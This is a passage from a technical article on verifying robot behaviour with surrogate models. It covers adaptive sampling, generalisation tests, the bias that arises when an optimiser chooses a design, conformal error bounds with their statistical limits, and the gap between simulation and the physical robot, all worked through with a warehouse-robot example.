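where *s*² is the Gaussian process's variance and α is a weight between 0 and 0.99. After each run, the program compares the actual error with the estimate. If the estimate was too low, α rises, and the next run is more likely to fall in a region where predictions have been poor. If it was too high, α falls, and the next run is more likely to fall in an empty region.

For the warehouse robot, one candidate might lie close to a run that the model mispredicted by 0.15 m, in a well-sampled region with a standard deviation of 0.03 m. Another might lie in an empty region with a standard deviation of 0.09 m, where the nearest run was mispredicted by only 0.02 m. With α at 0.5, the values are 0.0117 and 0.0043, so the program simulates the first candidate. With α at 0.1, the values are 0.0031 and 0.0073, so it simulates the second.

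Innes and Ramamoorthy calculated robustness by averaging over moments and requirements instead of taking the usual minimum and maximum. The resulting score keeps the same sign but changes more smoothly from one environment to the next, so it is easier to predict. However, it no longer gives the closest approach in metres.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks with budgets of 10 to 200 runs, and measured the error at 1,000 points spread across the range of environments. In the first task, an arm had to bring its gripper within 5 cm of a cube in one second, and the cube's position on the table varied. The true scores formed an arc, with failures at the far edges of the table and in a small zone near the arm's base. With 50 runs, the adaptive plan revealed the arc, but the random and evenly spread plans did not. The adaptive plan was more accurate at most budgets, although it made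 little difference below about 30 runs, when the model was still too poor to guide the choice of runs. The evenly spread plan's accuracy rose and fell as the budget grew, because adding a single run rearranges all its points.

In another task, a learned policy had to knock a puck onto a target and make it stay there. The policy was learned in a simulation with a table friction of 0.1, and Innes and Ramamoorthy tested it at 0.06. The adaptive plan needed 50 to 60 runs to catch up with the even one and was better after that. Its model showed the expected failures on the far side of the table, where the puck slid off. It also showed an unexpected patch of failures in one corner, where the arm overshot and couldn't get behind the puck in time to correct it. An ordinary search for a single failure could have stopped at the far side and missed the patch.

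### Where behaviour changes abruptly

In the remaining task, the arm had to carry a cube from one container to another without dropping it. The adaptive plan lost its advantage over the even plan here and performed about as well, though both still did better than random sampling. Only the cube's mass varied, from 20 to 70 g. The score was constant up to about 35 g and again from 60 g, when the cube was too heavy to lift. Between those masses, the score jumped repeatedly because a slightly heavier cube slipped from the gripper at a different point along the way.

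The main reason is the kernel, which assumes that scores vary at the same rate everywhere. No single rate suits a function that is flat in some places and jumps in others. If the engineer sets a slow rate, the model smooths over the jumps, but with a fast one, each run does little to improve predictions nearby, even in the flat parts.

A predictor that smooths over a jump in the margin can miss violations. Suppose the warehouse robot's load shifts during braking once it exceeds 35 kg, so that the margin drops from 0.30 m to −0.10 m. If the engineer has simulated loads of 34 and 38 kg, a straight line between the two results reaches zero at 37 kg, and every load between 35 and 37 kg is a missed violation. A more elaborate smooth curve would cross zero elsewhere, but the location of the jump can't be determined from those two results. Simulating 36 kg would narrow the gap. With six parameters,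 however, the jump occurs along a surface in the design space, and narrowing the gap everywhere along it takes far more runs.

Other robots have similar thresholds. A humanoid that receives a slightly harder push may fall instead of taking a step, and in a swarm of the kind that Mattson and colleagues studied, a small change in turning rate may replace circling with dispersal. A smooth predictor interpolates between the two outcomes, but often no behaviour exists between them. An engineer can reduce the resulting error by recording whether the event, such as a fall, occurred in each run, training a classifier to predict it, and fitting separate predictors to the runs with and without it. The jump then no longer distorts the predictions on either side of the boundary, although finding the boundary still takes many runs.

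### Four tests of generalisation

A predictor can be accurate on one set of unsampled designs and useless on another, so the choice of test cases matters as much as the score:

| Cases kept out of fitting | In the warehouse | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of the designs | 40 of 200 simulated combinations | The predictor is accurate on average for designs drawn in the same way |
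| A whole family of designs | Every robot with a three-wheeled base | It carries over to a family that is about as different from the rest |
| Values beyond the sampled range | Loads of 40 to 50 kg, after fitting on lighter ones | The fitted trend continues that far in that direction |
| Designs that an optimiser chose by their predicted scores | The 20 designs with the highest predicted margins | The predictor is accurate on the designs that the team is about to choose |

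Even the random test is easy to get wrong. In one study, Yao and colleagues simulated 54 versions of a soft gripper's finger and trained a network to supply the polynomial for any new version. They report an R² above 0.99, but they calculated it on the full data set, which includes the versions used for training. This result shows that the network can reproduce its training data, but not how accurate it would be on a new version.

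One design typically yields many rows of data, such as one for each pressure or each moment of a run. If an engineer holds out rows at random, almost every held-out row has close neighbours from the same design in the training data. Holding out all the rows of a design avoids this.

Holding out a whole family is usually harder, and how much harder depends on the family. The clearest figures come from studies of policies. Spraggett (2025), in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, trained policies to get simulated humanoids up from the floor and tested them on robot models left out of training. On the Wolfgang robot, average success rose from 37% with one training robot to 86% with four. On Sigmaban, it stayed below 15% with one or two training robots and reached 40% to 46% with more. The choice of training robots also mattered, since a set of three very different robots with no intermediate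 ones gave at most 16%. When Spraggett held out each of the seven robots in turn, success was 72% on Wolfgang and between 17% and 42% on the other six.

Results look better when the held-out robots are chosen at random. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes policies trained on up to 80% of 1,012 generated robots and tested on the remaining 20%. Within a class such as humanoids, using all of the training robots instead of 5% of them could double the reward. For four- and six-legged robots, the gain levelled off at about 100 training robots.

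In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on hundreds of thousands of generated arms. It succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 simulated episodes in which both the arm and the scene were new. The new arms came from the same generator as the training arms and had passed the same checks, which rejected more than 99% of candidates. The policy also completed 13 of 20 trials on a physical arm it had not been trained on.

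These studies measure how often a policy succeeds, not how accurately a predictor forecasts that success. A surrogate that forecast 15% success on Sigmaban with two training robots would have been about right, even though the policy mostly failed. The studies do show that results on one held-out family, such as Wolfgang, can differ greatly from results on another. A team that expects new kinds of robot should therefore hold out each family in turn and look at the worst result as well as the average.

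Cestero and colleagues' comparison is closer to a family test for surrogates, because it includes data from sources that a surrogate was not trained on. Their Sobol-trained surrogates would probably have passed a random test on the legged robots' evenly spread states, but their average score across all sources was below −1.

Beyond the sampled range, predictions depend largely on the predictor's form. The Gaussian process in the load example would predict the average margin, 0.12 m, for a 500 kg load, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. That counts as a pass, although the robot could hardly stop with such a load. The standard deviation is as large as this model allows, but it still describes the variation among ordinary loads.

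A surrogate can also be extrapolating when each input is within its sampled range. Yao and colleagues fitted a polynomial to one module of a bellows and used it to predict how far chains of modules would extend. Compared with the full simulation, it underestimated the movement by 16% of the range for two modules and by 30% for ten, because it left out the modules' effects on one another. They claim accuracy only for interpolation within a family of actuators and the ranges they sampled, and say they have done little testing beyond those.

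### When an optimiser chooses the design

A predictor's accuracy on random designs is weak evidence of its accuracy on the one design that a search selects. Suppose an engineer predicts the margins of 1,000 candidate robots. The true margins and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the true margins average zero. A test on random designs then gives a mean absolute error of 0.08 m.

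The predicted margins vary more than the true ones because they include the errors. Their standard deviation is √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.141 m. The largest of 1,000 normally distributed values lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top design has a predicted margin of about 0.46 m. Half of the variance in the predictions comes from errors, so on average half of that 0.46 m is error and the true margin is about 0.23 m. The top design is good, but its margin is likely to be greatly overestimated.

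The overestimate grows with the number of designs, even though the predictor stays the same:

| Designs searched | Predicted margin of the top design | Its average true margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 m | 0.11 m |
| 100 | 0.35 m | 0.18 m |
| 1,000 | 0.46 m | 0.23 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 m | 0.34 m |

If the operator needs a margin of 0.30 m, the top design out of 1,000 is predicted to exceed that by 0.16 m, but it meets the requirement only about one time in six. If the predictor's error were halved, the top design would have a predicted margin of 0.36 m and a true margin of 0.29 m, so the operator would get both a better robot and a better estimate. The operator could also simulate the 20 designs with the highest predictions and choose the one with the largest simulated margin. Its true margin would average about 0.31 m if the simulator is exact.

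A Gaussian process whose assumptions hold would largely avoid the overestimate, because it pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. In this example, it would halve each predicted lead. But its assumptions rarely hold exactly, and real errors aren't independent across designs, so a predictor can overestimate whole regions of designs. An optimiser that follows rising predictions will tend to end up in one of those regions.

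Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) show this happening in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, where they optimised a small glider's wing together with its flight. They predicted the forces on the wing with NeuralFoil, a neural network that was trained on results from the aerodynamic simulator XFoil and is about a thousand times faster than XFoil. NeuralFoil also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which falls as a wing becomes less like those in its training data.

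They required a confidence of at least 0.6, but only for air speeds and angles close to those of the planned flight. Requiring it for every condition would have ruled out good wings because of conditions they never meet. Each change to the wing changes the best flight, so the program recalculates the relevant conditions at every step.

To test the requirement, they designed a wing for short landings with and without it. The predicted cost, where lower is better, was 192 with the requirement and 160 without it. But without the requirement, the confidence dropped almost to zero, and the optimiser produced an impossible wing whose upper surface crossed its lower one. XFoil found no solution for that wing at 92% of the conditions near the flight path, and at the rest the surrogate's median error was 13%. With the requirement, the confidence was 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%. The comparison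 covers only one task, but the failure was severe and could not be detected from the predicted cost.

A confidence limit keeps the optimiser out of regions where the surrogate is unreliable. Within the remaining regions, the optimiser still tends to pick designs that the surrogate predicts to be better than they are, so the chosen design needs to be checked against the reference. Affinita and colleagues recalculated every final design with XFoil.

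Yao and colleagues also made such a check, for an actuator that had to curl into a helix. They had trained the networks used in the search on 24 designs. The chosen actuator's predicted average distance from the target shape was 4.51 mm. When they rebuilt its model from new finite-element simulations, the average distance was 5.05 mm, 12% more. The largest distance was 8.19 mm, slightly less than the predicted 8.46 mm. For their optimised gripper, they report an error of 3.2%, but this is the error of a polynomial refitted to new simulations of that gripper, so it doesn't measure how well the original network predicted the gripper's behaviour.

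### Searching for failures

An engineer can also search for the situations with the worst predicted scores. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) did this for a robot arm working with a simulated person. In one task, the person steered the arm with a joystick while the robot guessed the target and helped. In the other, the person labelled packages while the robot stamped them, and the two couldn't work on the same package at once.

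Their surrogate takes a description of the scenario, such as the positions of the objects, and predicts where the robot will move and, in the package task, where the person will move. From these predictions it estimates how long the task will take and two descriptive measures, such as the distance between the objects. The search divides the range of these two measures into a grid and looks for the slowest scenario in each cell, so it returns varied failures rather than many copies of one. The simulator then runs the selected scenarios, the surrogate is retrained on the results, and the cycle repeats until the simulator has run 10,000 scenarios.

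Bhatt and colleagues compared searches by a score that rewards both slow scenarios and variety. The surrogate-guided searches beat random search in all three settings they tried, and beat MAP-Elites, an established search without a surrogate, in two of them. The surrogate saved computing time only in the package task, where a simulation takes a couple of minutes. In the joystick task, where a simulation takes a few seconds, training and searching the surrogate took more time than it saved.

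The surrogates didn't have to be very accurate for this. Bhatt and colleagues tested each on scenarios from another run of the same search. In the joystick task, which has a 10-second limit, the average error in completion time was 0.35 to 0.64 seconds. Only 2% to 4% of predictions fell in the correct cell of the grid, and the average miss was 6 to 11 cells. The selected scenarios were still varied, and the simulator supplied their true scores. The errors are probably larger on scenarios that a surrogate selects for itself, because a different surrogate guided the search that produced the test scenarios.

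When such a search finds a failure, one run can confirm it. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of their scenarios on a real arm, with a person copying the simulated person's movements. In one, the robot misjudged which package the person would take next, moved towards the same one, and then had to go all the way back to another. These runs show that such failures can happen outside the simulator. Because the team chose the four scenarios, the runs don't show what share of the simulated failures would carry over or how often people would cause them.

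Confirmation matters because some reported failures are false. During development, the search found scenarios in which the simulated arm couldn't reach a package that the real arm could, because of small errors in the file describing the robot. The team ran each surrogate-guided search five times in each setting, which shows how much the results vary by chance. A replication by another team would be a stronger test, since its own simulator would be unlikely to contain the same mistakes.

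A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. If the warehouse surrogate predicts a margin of 0.20 m where the true margin is −0.10 m, the search can pass over that situation, and the simulator then never runs it. Retraining won't necessarily correct this. The search selects scenarios that the surrogate wrongly predicts will fail, so the simulator exposes those mistakes, but a wrong prediction of a safe run can remain through every cycle. The grid helps by making the search try different kinds of scenario, but each cell can still contain situations that the search never tries.

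The search method can also miss failures even when every score is exact. In the joystick task, MAP-Elites found no failures in scenarios where the person steered almost perfectly and the targets were far apart. The surrogate-guided searches did find failures there, so anyone relying on MAP-Elites would have wrongly concluded that these scenarios were safe.

If the operator simulates 300 situations drawn at random from those expected in service and finds no violation, the violation rate in the simulator is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one violation in 95% of such samples. This bound holds even if the surrogate is poor. A surrogate-guided search that finds no violation in 300 simulations doesn't give such a bound, but it is more likely than random runs to find a rare failure if the surrogate is good. The operator can divide the runs between the two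 methods, using the search to find failures to fix and the random runs to estimate how often violations occur.

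## Putting a statistical bound on the predictor's error

A test on held-out designs gives a predictor's average error, but an operator who sees a predicted margin of 0.12 m needs to know whether the true margin could be negative. A δ-surrogate, whose error never exceeds δ, could answer this, but simulation cannot confirm that limit because there are infinitely many settings to check.

Fan and colleagues therefore let the error of their *probabilistic surrogate* exceed δ in a small share ε of cases. If μ(θ) is the score that the surrogate predicts for parameters θ, and ρ(θ) is the robustness of the simulated run, the requirement is

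P(|ρ(θ) − μ(θ)| ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε for θ drawn from a stated distribution

Conformal prediction finds a suitable δ for any regression model, often from a few hundred runs.

### How held-out errors become an interval

The engineer draws parameter settings at random from the distribution expected in service, simulates them and scores each run for robustness. A program randomly splits the runs into two halves, fits the surrogate to one half and measures the surrogate's absolute error on each run in the other half, the calibration set. It sorts the *n* errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the bound *d*.

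Suppose the warehouse operator has 200 runs and permits an error rate of 5%. The calibration set has 100 runs, and 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so the bound is the 96th smallest error. If that error is 0.09 m, a predicted margin of 0.12 m gives an interval from 0.03 m to 0.21 m, and the robot passes. A predicted margin of 0.07 m gives an interval from −0.02 m to 0.16 m, so the result is inconclusive.

The theorem behind the method guarantees that the interval contains a new run's score with at least 95% probability. When the new run's error is ranked with the 100 calibration errors from smallest to largest, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places, because all 101 runs come from the same distribution and none was used to fit the surrogate. If it takes one of the first 96 places, at most 95 calibration errors are smaller, so it can't exceed the 96th smallest calibration error. The probability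 of this is 96/101, or 95.05%. The argument fails for runs used in fitting, because a model usually has smaller errors on those than on new runs.

The proof holds even if the surrogate is inaccurate. A poor surrogate has large calibration errors and therefore wide intervals, which leave more verdicts undecided. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum size of the calibration set as (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 runs for a 5% error rate and 99 for 1%. With fewer runs, the required position lies beyond the end of the sorted list of calibration errors, and the only valid bound is infinite.

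Lindemann and colleagues also tested the procedure on a simulated robot that had to reach two places whose positions it knew only from noisy sensors. They repeated the test 500 times, each time with a new calibration set and a new test case. A bound designed to hold in 95% of cases held in 96.3% with 100 calibration runs, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. More calibration data did not raise the average coverage because the formula sets it in advance.

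A safety check needs only the lower end of the interval, since an underestimated margin does no harm. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses an interval with no upper end. The warehouse engineer can do the same by sorting the signed errors (predicted margin minus true margin) instead of their absolute values. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the bound falls from 0.09 m to about 0.076 m, and the lower limit for a prediction of 0.12 m rises from 0.03 m to 0.044 m.

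### Approving whole regions

The operator may want to approve a range of conditions, such as all loads up to 30 kg in aisles at least 2 m wide. The engineer then draws the runs from that range only, computes *d*, and searches for the surrogate's lowest and highest predictions there. Fan and colleagues call the range safe if the lowest prediction minus *d* is positive, and unsafe if the highest prediction plus *d* is negative. Otherwise they split the range and simulate new runs in each part. "Safe" is meant to imply that at least 95% of runs in the range conform, so a safe range can still contain violations.

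The simplest version halves a region along a randomly chosen parameter. Another fits a Gaussian process and splits the region at the point of greatest variance, which becomes a corner of every new part. Such a split produces four parts when there are two parameters and 64 when there are six, as with the warehouse robot.

They tried both versions on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to roll backwards to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. The starting position and speed varied, and the car had to reach its goal within 10 seconds. With 100 runs per region and a permitted error of 5%, splitting by variance labelled 88.72% of the parameter range safe and 11.28% unsafe. It needed 364 regions, or 36,400 simulations, compared with 457 regions for random halving.

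No part of the range remained undecided, partly because of how the program labelled the smallest regions. When a region reached the minimum size without a verdict, the program called it unsafe if it could find one violation there. The unsafe share can therefore include small regions in which most runs conform.

The results were less reliable for an F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. The method classified 96.09% of the range as unsafe, which matched poorly with a dense grid of simulations. The true scores changed irregularly, and most were negative. Qin, Xia and colleagues suggest in the journal version, *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2024), that the surrogate fitted the negative scores and missed the rest. The same mistake would lead a warehouse operator to forbid conditions that the robot can handle.

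A more basic problem with the case studies of a simulated artificial pancreas is that they had too few calibration runs. Each region had 10 runs, which left five for calibration. For a 5% error rate, the formula requires the sixth smallest calibration error, but there are only five. Even using the largest would give a coverage of only 5/6, or 83%. Fan and colleagues nevertheless report 95% confidence for these cases. In the case with five meals a day, they called the whole range safe, although their own reference data showed violations in 6.6% of it.

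### An average over cases

The 95% coverage is an average over all the runs the robot might make. Suppose 4% of the warehouse robot's runs go through one narrow aisle, where it always comes too close to people but the surrogate always predicts a margin of 0.12 m. If the intervals are right for 99% of the other runs, the overall coverage is 0.96 × 0.99, or 95%. The guarantee holds, even though the robot passes the check and then violates the requirement every time it uses that aisle. The calibration set may not reveal the problem, because about four of its 100 runs come from the aisle and the bound uses the 96th smallest error, which excludes the four largest.

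A guarantee for every individual case would prevent this, but Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that an exact one is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) explains that if conditions vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee has to return infinitely large sets. This is because no calibration run has exactly the same load and aisle width as the next run, so the calibration runs provide no information about that exact case unless the engineer assumes that similar conditions produce similar errors. The 2025 paper therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, such as control of the error rate in the neighbourhood of a case.

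The engineer can also name groups of cases in advance and calibrate each one separately. A separate bound for the narrow aisle needs at least 19 calibration runs from that aisle. A simulator can produce these on request, but the aisle accounts for only 4% of the robot's ordinary runs, so a random sample of those would need about 475 runs to include 19 from the aisle.

*Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) describes a single bound that varies with the conditions and can serve several groups at once. Its guarantees cover groups that are listed in advance and each make up at least 1/*K* of all cases. Including the aisle would require *K* to be at least 25. An earlier result that the paper cites limits the error in a group's coverage to *Km*/(*n* + 1), where *m* is the number of functions that describe the groups and *n* is the number of calibration runs. With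 two functions, one for the aisle and one for everywhere else, this limit is about 50 percentage points for 100 runs and one point for 5,000, so small groups still need many runs even with a method designed for them.

Testing whether a group's coverage is right also takes many runs. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) shows that a group's measured coverage depends on the size of its test sample as well as the size of the calibration set. If the engineer tests 20 runs from the aisle and 19 scores fall inside their intervals, the measured coverage is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 75% to almost 100%.

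Letting the intervals vary in width can make them more informative. Qin and colleagues used the same *d* throughout each region and suggested varying widths as future work. For example, the engineer can divide each calibration error by the Gaussian process's standard deviation before sorting. If the resulting bound is 2, the interval extends two standard deviations either side of the prediction, which is 0.06 m where the standard deviation is 0.03 m and 0.18 m where it is 0.09 m. This helps in the aisle only if the Gaussian process is uncertain there, and coverage is still guaranteed only on average.

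Averages over all candidates are particularly misleading for a design that an optimiser has chosen. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate robots, the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 0.10 m, so 95% were within about 0.20 m of zero. But the highest prediction is usually high partly because it is a large overestimate, so an interval of 0.20 m either side of it would contain that candidate's true margin only about a third of the time.

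The counting argument also assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. This rules out runs selected by adaptive sampling, and calibration runs with new wheels don't support a bound for a robot whose wheels have worn down. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one correction for such shifts, but these corrections need some data from the new conditions. The runs may also not be independent. A hundred runs recorded in one afternoon with the same two workers contain less information than a hundred spread over a year.

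### The luck of one calibration set

The 95% figure is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the operator has only one. If that set happens to contain few difficult runs, the bound is too small, and every later prediction uses that same bound.

Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the true coverage when the errors vary continuously. With 100 calibration runs and a permitted error of 5%, it is a beta distribution with parameters 96 and 5, which has a mean of 95.05% and a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. The true coverage is below 95% for about 44% of calibration sets and below 91% for about 5% of them. With 1,000 calibration runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points.

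An operator who wants to be 95% confident that this particular bound covers at least 95% of cases needs a stricter bound. A simple correction is to raise the target coverage by √(ln(1/β)/(2*n*)), where β is the accepted risk of a misleading calibration set and *n* is the number of calibration runs. With β at 5% and 100 runs, this adds 12 points to the 95%, so the target exceeds 100% and the bound is infinite. The correction needs about 640 runs to give a finite bound. Calculating directly from the beta distribution is less conservative. With 100 runs, the engineer can take the 99th smallest error instead of the 96th. If that error is 0.13 m instead of 0.09 m, a robot with a predicted margin of 0.12 m no longer passes.

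*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses this stricter kind of guarantee because its controller relies on one fixed calibration set throughout operation. The same reasoning applies to a warehouse robot that engineers calibrate once and then run for months.

### Splitting regions after seeing the results

Region splitting makes chance in the sampling matter more because the program repeats the procedure hundreds of times and treats lucky and unlucky samples differently. It stops testing a region that passes, but splits an undecided region and tests the parts with new runs.

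Of the 100 runs in each region, 50 are for calibration, and *d* is the 49th smallest calibration error. When a region passes, the surrogate predicts a score above *d* everywhere in it. A violation has a score below zero, so the surrogate's error on any violation in a passing region must be larger than *d*. At most one of the 50 calibration errors can be larger than the 49th smallest, so a region can pass only if at most one of its calibration runs is a violation.

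This limits how often a bad region passes, but only loosely. If 6% of the runs in a region are violations, the chance of drawing at most one violation in 50 runs is 19%. If 10% are violations, the chance is 3.4%. The probability of passing may be lower, since the surrogate also has to predict a large enough margin. But if such a region passes, the claim that at least 95% of its runs conform is false.

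Fan and colleagues state that claim for every region that passes, and extend it to all safe regions together. Their proof holds on average over calibration sets, for regions fixed beforehand. It doesn't account for the program choosing regions based on earlier results, or using the same data to compute the bound and to decide whether a region passes. Drawing new runs after each split avoids directly reusing old errors, but the regions that pass are still more likely than others to have had lucky samples.

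*Valid selection* methods correct for a choice made after seeing the data. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) builds several sets at a stricter coverage level, 1 − (α − τ)e^(−η), so that the chosen set still has coverage 1 − α. Here η and τ describe how strongly the choice may depend on the data. If τ is 0 and η is 0.7, the original sets need about 97.5% coverage for the chosen one to keep 95%. The correction also preserves guarantees for groups. However, it applies to a choice from a given list of predictors, so it doesn't directly cover a program that keeps creating new regions.

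Another solution is to choose the regions using one dataset and compute their bounds using another. The engineer still has to account for the chance that any one of the bounds fails. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for errors in a robot's perception. These errors often depend on the robot's state, since a camera image may blur at high speed and laser beams may reflect badly at certain angles. The paper's program divides the possible states into regions and calculates a bound on the perception error in each.

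Here the regions divide the states within a run, so a single run can pass through several of them and every bound has to hold. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error among the regions. With five regions, each with an error rate of 1%, the chance that any of the five bounds fails during a run is at most 5%, however the failures are related. Each bound then needs at least 99 calibration runs, instead of the 19 needed for a single bound with a 5% error rate. The shares don't have to be equal, and the program can give a larger one to a region with large errors, where it tightens the bound most.

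For each region, they use one score per run, the largest perception error that occurred while the robot was there. This takes far fewer calibration runs than a separate bound for each moment, which would have to split the 5% among all the moments. A 60-second warehouse run with ten measurements a second has 600 moments, so each would get 0.0083%, and a finite bound would take almost 12,000 calibration runs.

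The last step is a worst-case calculation. A program uses the known equations of motion and the regional error bounds to compute every state the robot could reach, and checks that none is unsafe. Geng and colleagues applied this to Mountain Car with a camera and to a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases, the computed sets of reachable states were considerably smaller than those from an earlier method whose bounds varied over time, so the check was less likely to reject a safe robot. The calculation assumes that the equations of motion are right, which is a stronger assumption than Fan and colleagues make about their simulator's contents.

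A simpler option is for the warehouse engineer to keep the approved regions fixed once the splitting is finished, draw new runs at random from all of them together, and count the violations. These runs played no part in choosing the regions, so luck in the earlier samples doesn't bias the count.

### Testing without a surrogate

Such a count needs few runs and no surrogate. The earlier example took 300 runs to put the violation rate below 1%, but 59 runs without a violation are enough for 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs conform, because 0.95^59 is 4.8%.

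With the same confidence, at least 95% of future runs will have a margin no smaller than the lowest among those 59 runs. The same calculation applies to a surrogate's errors. If the engineer takes the largest error in 59 calibration runs as the bound, it covers at least 95% of cases with 95% confidence. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) examines when conformal prediction, testing on held-out data and a third method, scenario optimisation, give equivalent bounds. Only scenario optimisation with discarded samples provides a predictor and its guarantee together, while the other two methods measure the uncertainty of an existing predictor.

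The operator must fix the number of runs in advance. A 59-run test fails if any run violates the specification. A plan that tolerates one violation needs 93 runs to support the same conclusion. Repeating the test until it passes invalidates its result, just as repeated splitting weakens a regional guarantee. A robot that violates its specification in 5% of runs has a 63% chance of passing at least one of twenty 59-run tests.

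Qin and colleagues accept that plain statistical testing may need fewer simulations than their method. They also compared the surrogate's verdicts on regions with estimates made directly from the simulated scores. One estimate was the *value at risk*, here a margin that 95% of the runs reach. The methods disagreed about at most 2.5% of the regions with 100 or more runs per region, and about 6% to 28% with 50 runs, depending on the estimate. Agreement doesn't show that both are right, because a rare violation can be missing from both samples. But Qin and colleagues point out that a surrogate can also fail in another way, because if its training runs include no violations from a small dangerous area, it may predict a comfortable margin there and help the region pass.

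Unlike a plain test, a surrogate distinguishes between cases. Fifty-nine conforming runs yield one figure for the whole warehouse and don't show whether the remaining violations involve heavy loads, narrow aisles or fast walkers. A surrogate predicts a margin for specific conditions, such as a 35 kg load in a 1.8 m aisle, and region splitting produces a map of where the robot may work. If the robot fails in 11% of conditions, a plain test rejects it, but the map can show which conditions to forbid. The operator can then retest the robot on the remaining conditions with 59 new runs.

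Neither approach makes it cheap to rule out very rare failures:

| Violation or error rate | Runs without a violation, for 95% confidence | Fewest calibration runs for a finite conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 999,999 |

The numbers in the last column are smaller only because they give a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets. Both columns are inversely proportional to the rate. At a minute per run, three million runs would occupy one simulator for 5.7 years, and a faster surrogate doesn't help because the runs have to come from the reference. An engineer can get a lower rate from fewer runs by assuming, for example, that the surrogate's errors follow a normal distribution. The one-in-a-million rate would then depend on how well that assumption describes the largest errors,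 and a few hundred runs contain almost none of those.

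## Checking simulated results against the physical robot

A statistical bound on a surrogate's error shows how far its predictions may be from the simulator's results, but the physical robot may behave differently from both. Suppose the warehouse surrogate matches its simulator exactly, and both give a margin of 0.12 m. If the simulator assumes new wheels but the robot's have worn as in the earlier example, the robot travels 0.28 m further before stopping, so its true margin is −0.16 m. More simulated runs wouldn't reveal this, because they would all use the braking rate for new wheels.

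*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well a given policy does in each. Simulators typically treat robots as rigid, simplify contact and friction, ignore the loss of motor torque as a battery drains, and replace people with agents that follow set paths. How much these simplifications matter depends on the policy. An error in the simulated braking rate has little effect on a warehouse robot that always moves slowly past people, but it can cause a robot that brakes late to fail.

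The operator can roughly measure the reality gap from existing logs, without new trials. A program replays the robot's recorded commands in the simulator and averages the squared distance between the simulated and recorded states. This *offline replay error* covers only conditions the robot has already met. The simulated robot also can't correct its course during the replay, so small errors that the real controller would have removed can build up.

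A more direct check is to calibrate the surrogate on physical runs, so that the conformal bound includes the simulator's error. But with only 19 runs, the minimum for a 95% bound, the bound equals the largest error in those runs and may be too wide to be useful. Other methods are designed to get more information from a similar number of trials.

### Learning where the simulator is accurate

The *transferability approach* uses physical trials to learn where the simulator is accurate. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) developed it on a four-legged robot with eight motors, whose gait depended on two numbers and was optimised to cover as much distance as possible in ten seconds. When the gait was optimised in simulation alone, the best gaits covered 1,294 mm on average in the simulator but only 411 mm on the robot. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly, and optimisation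 had selected gaits that benefited from this error.

Because only two numbers varied, the team could map the results for the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 tests on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulator showed four separate peaks of good gaits, but the robot seemed to have only one important peak. Gaits in a small region covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot, so the simulator was accurate for some good gaits. The task was to find them without thousands of physical tests.

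Mouret and colleagues fitted a second surrogate, which predicts how closely the robot's path will match the simulated one. Its inputs are three features of the simulated run: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. Every 20 rounds of an evolutionary search, the program picks the gait that differs most from the others, runs it on the robot and compares the two paths. The surrogate estimates the match for untested gaits from the tested ones, giving more weight to those with similar features. The search then looks for gaits that travel far in simulation and have a good predicted match.

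According to the summary in Cully and Mouret's *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), the chosen gait covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m on the robot, after 11 physical tests. In Mouret and colleagues' comparison, the approach beat optimising directly on the robot, adjusting a simulated gait on the robot afterwards, and fitting an ordinary surrogate to the distance walked. However, it did not find the best gait, since the best possible distance was about 1.5 m both in simulation and in reality.

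Their explanation is that predicting a mismatch is often easier than predicting performance. To predict the distance walked, a surrogate has to learn the robot's mechanics from a handful of tests, but a simple rule can identify many mismatches. For example, a gait in which the simulated robot leaps unrealistically high is unlikely to work on the real one.

The warehouse robot's braking error adds a stopping distance that grows with the square of its speed: 0.03 m at 0.5 m/s, 0.125 m at 1 m/s and 0.28 m at 1.5 m/s. A few physical trials at different speeds would show that a simulated margin of 0.12 m is enough only at the lowest of these speeds. They wouldn't reveal a mismatch caused by something absent from all of them, such as a wet floor.

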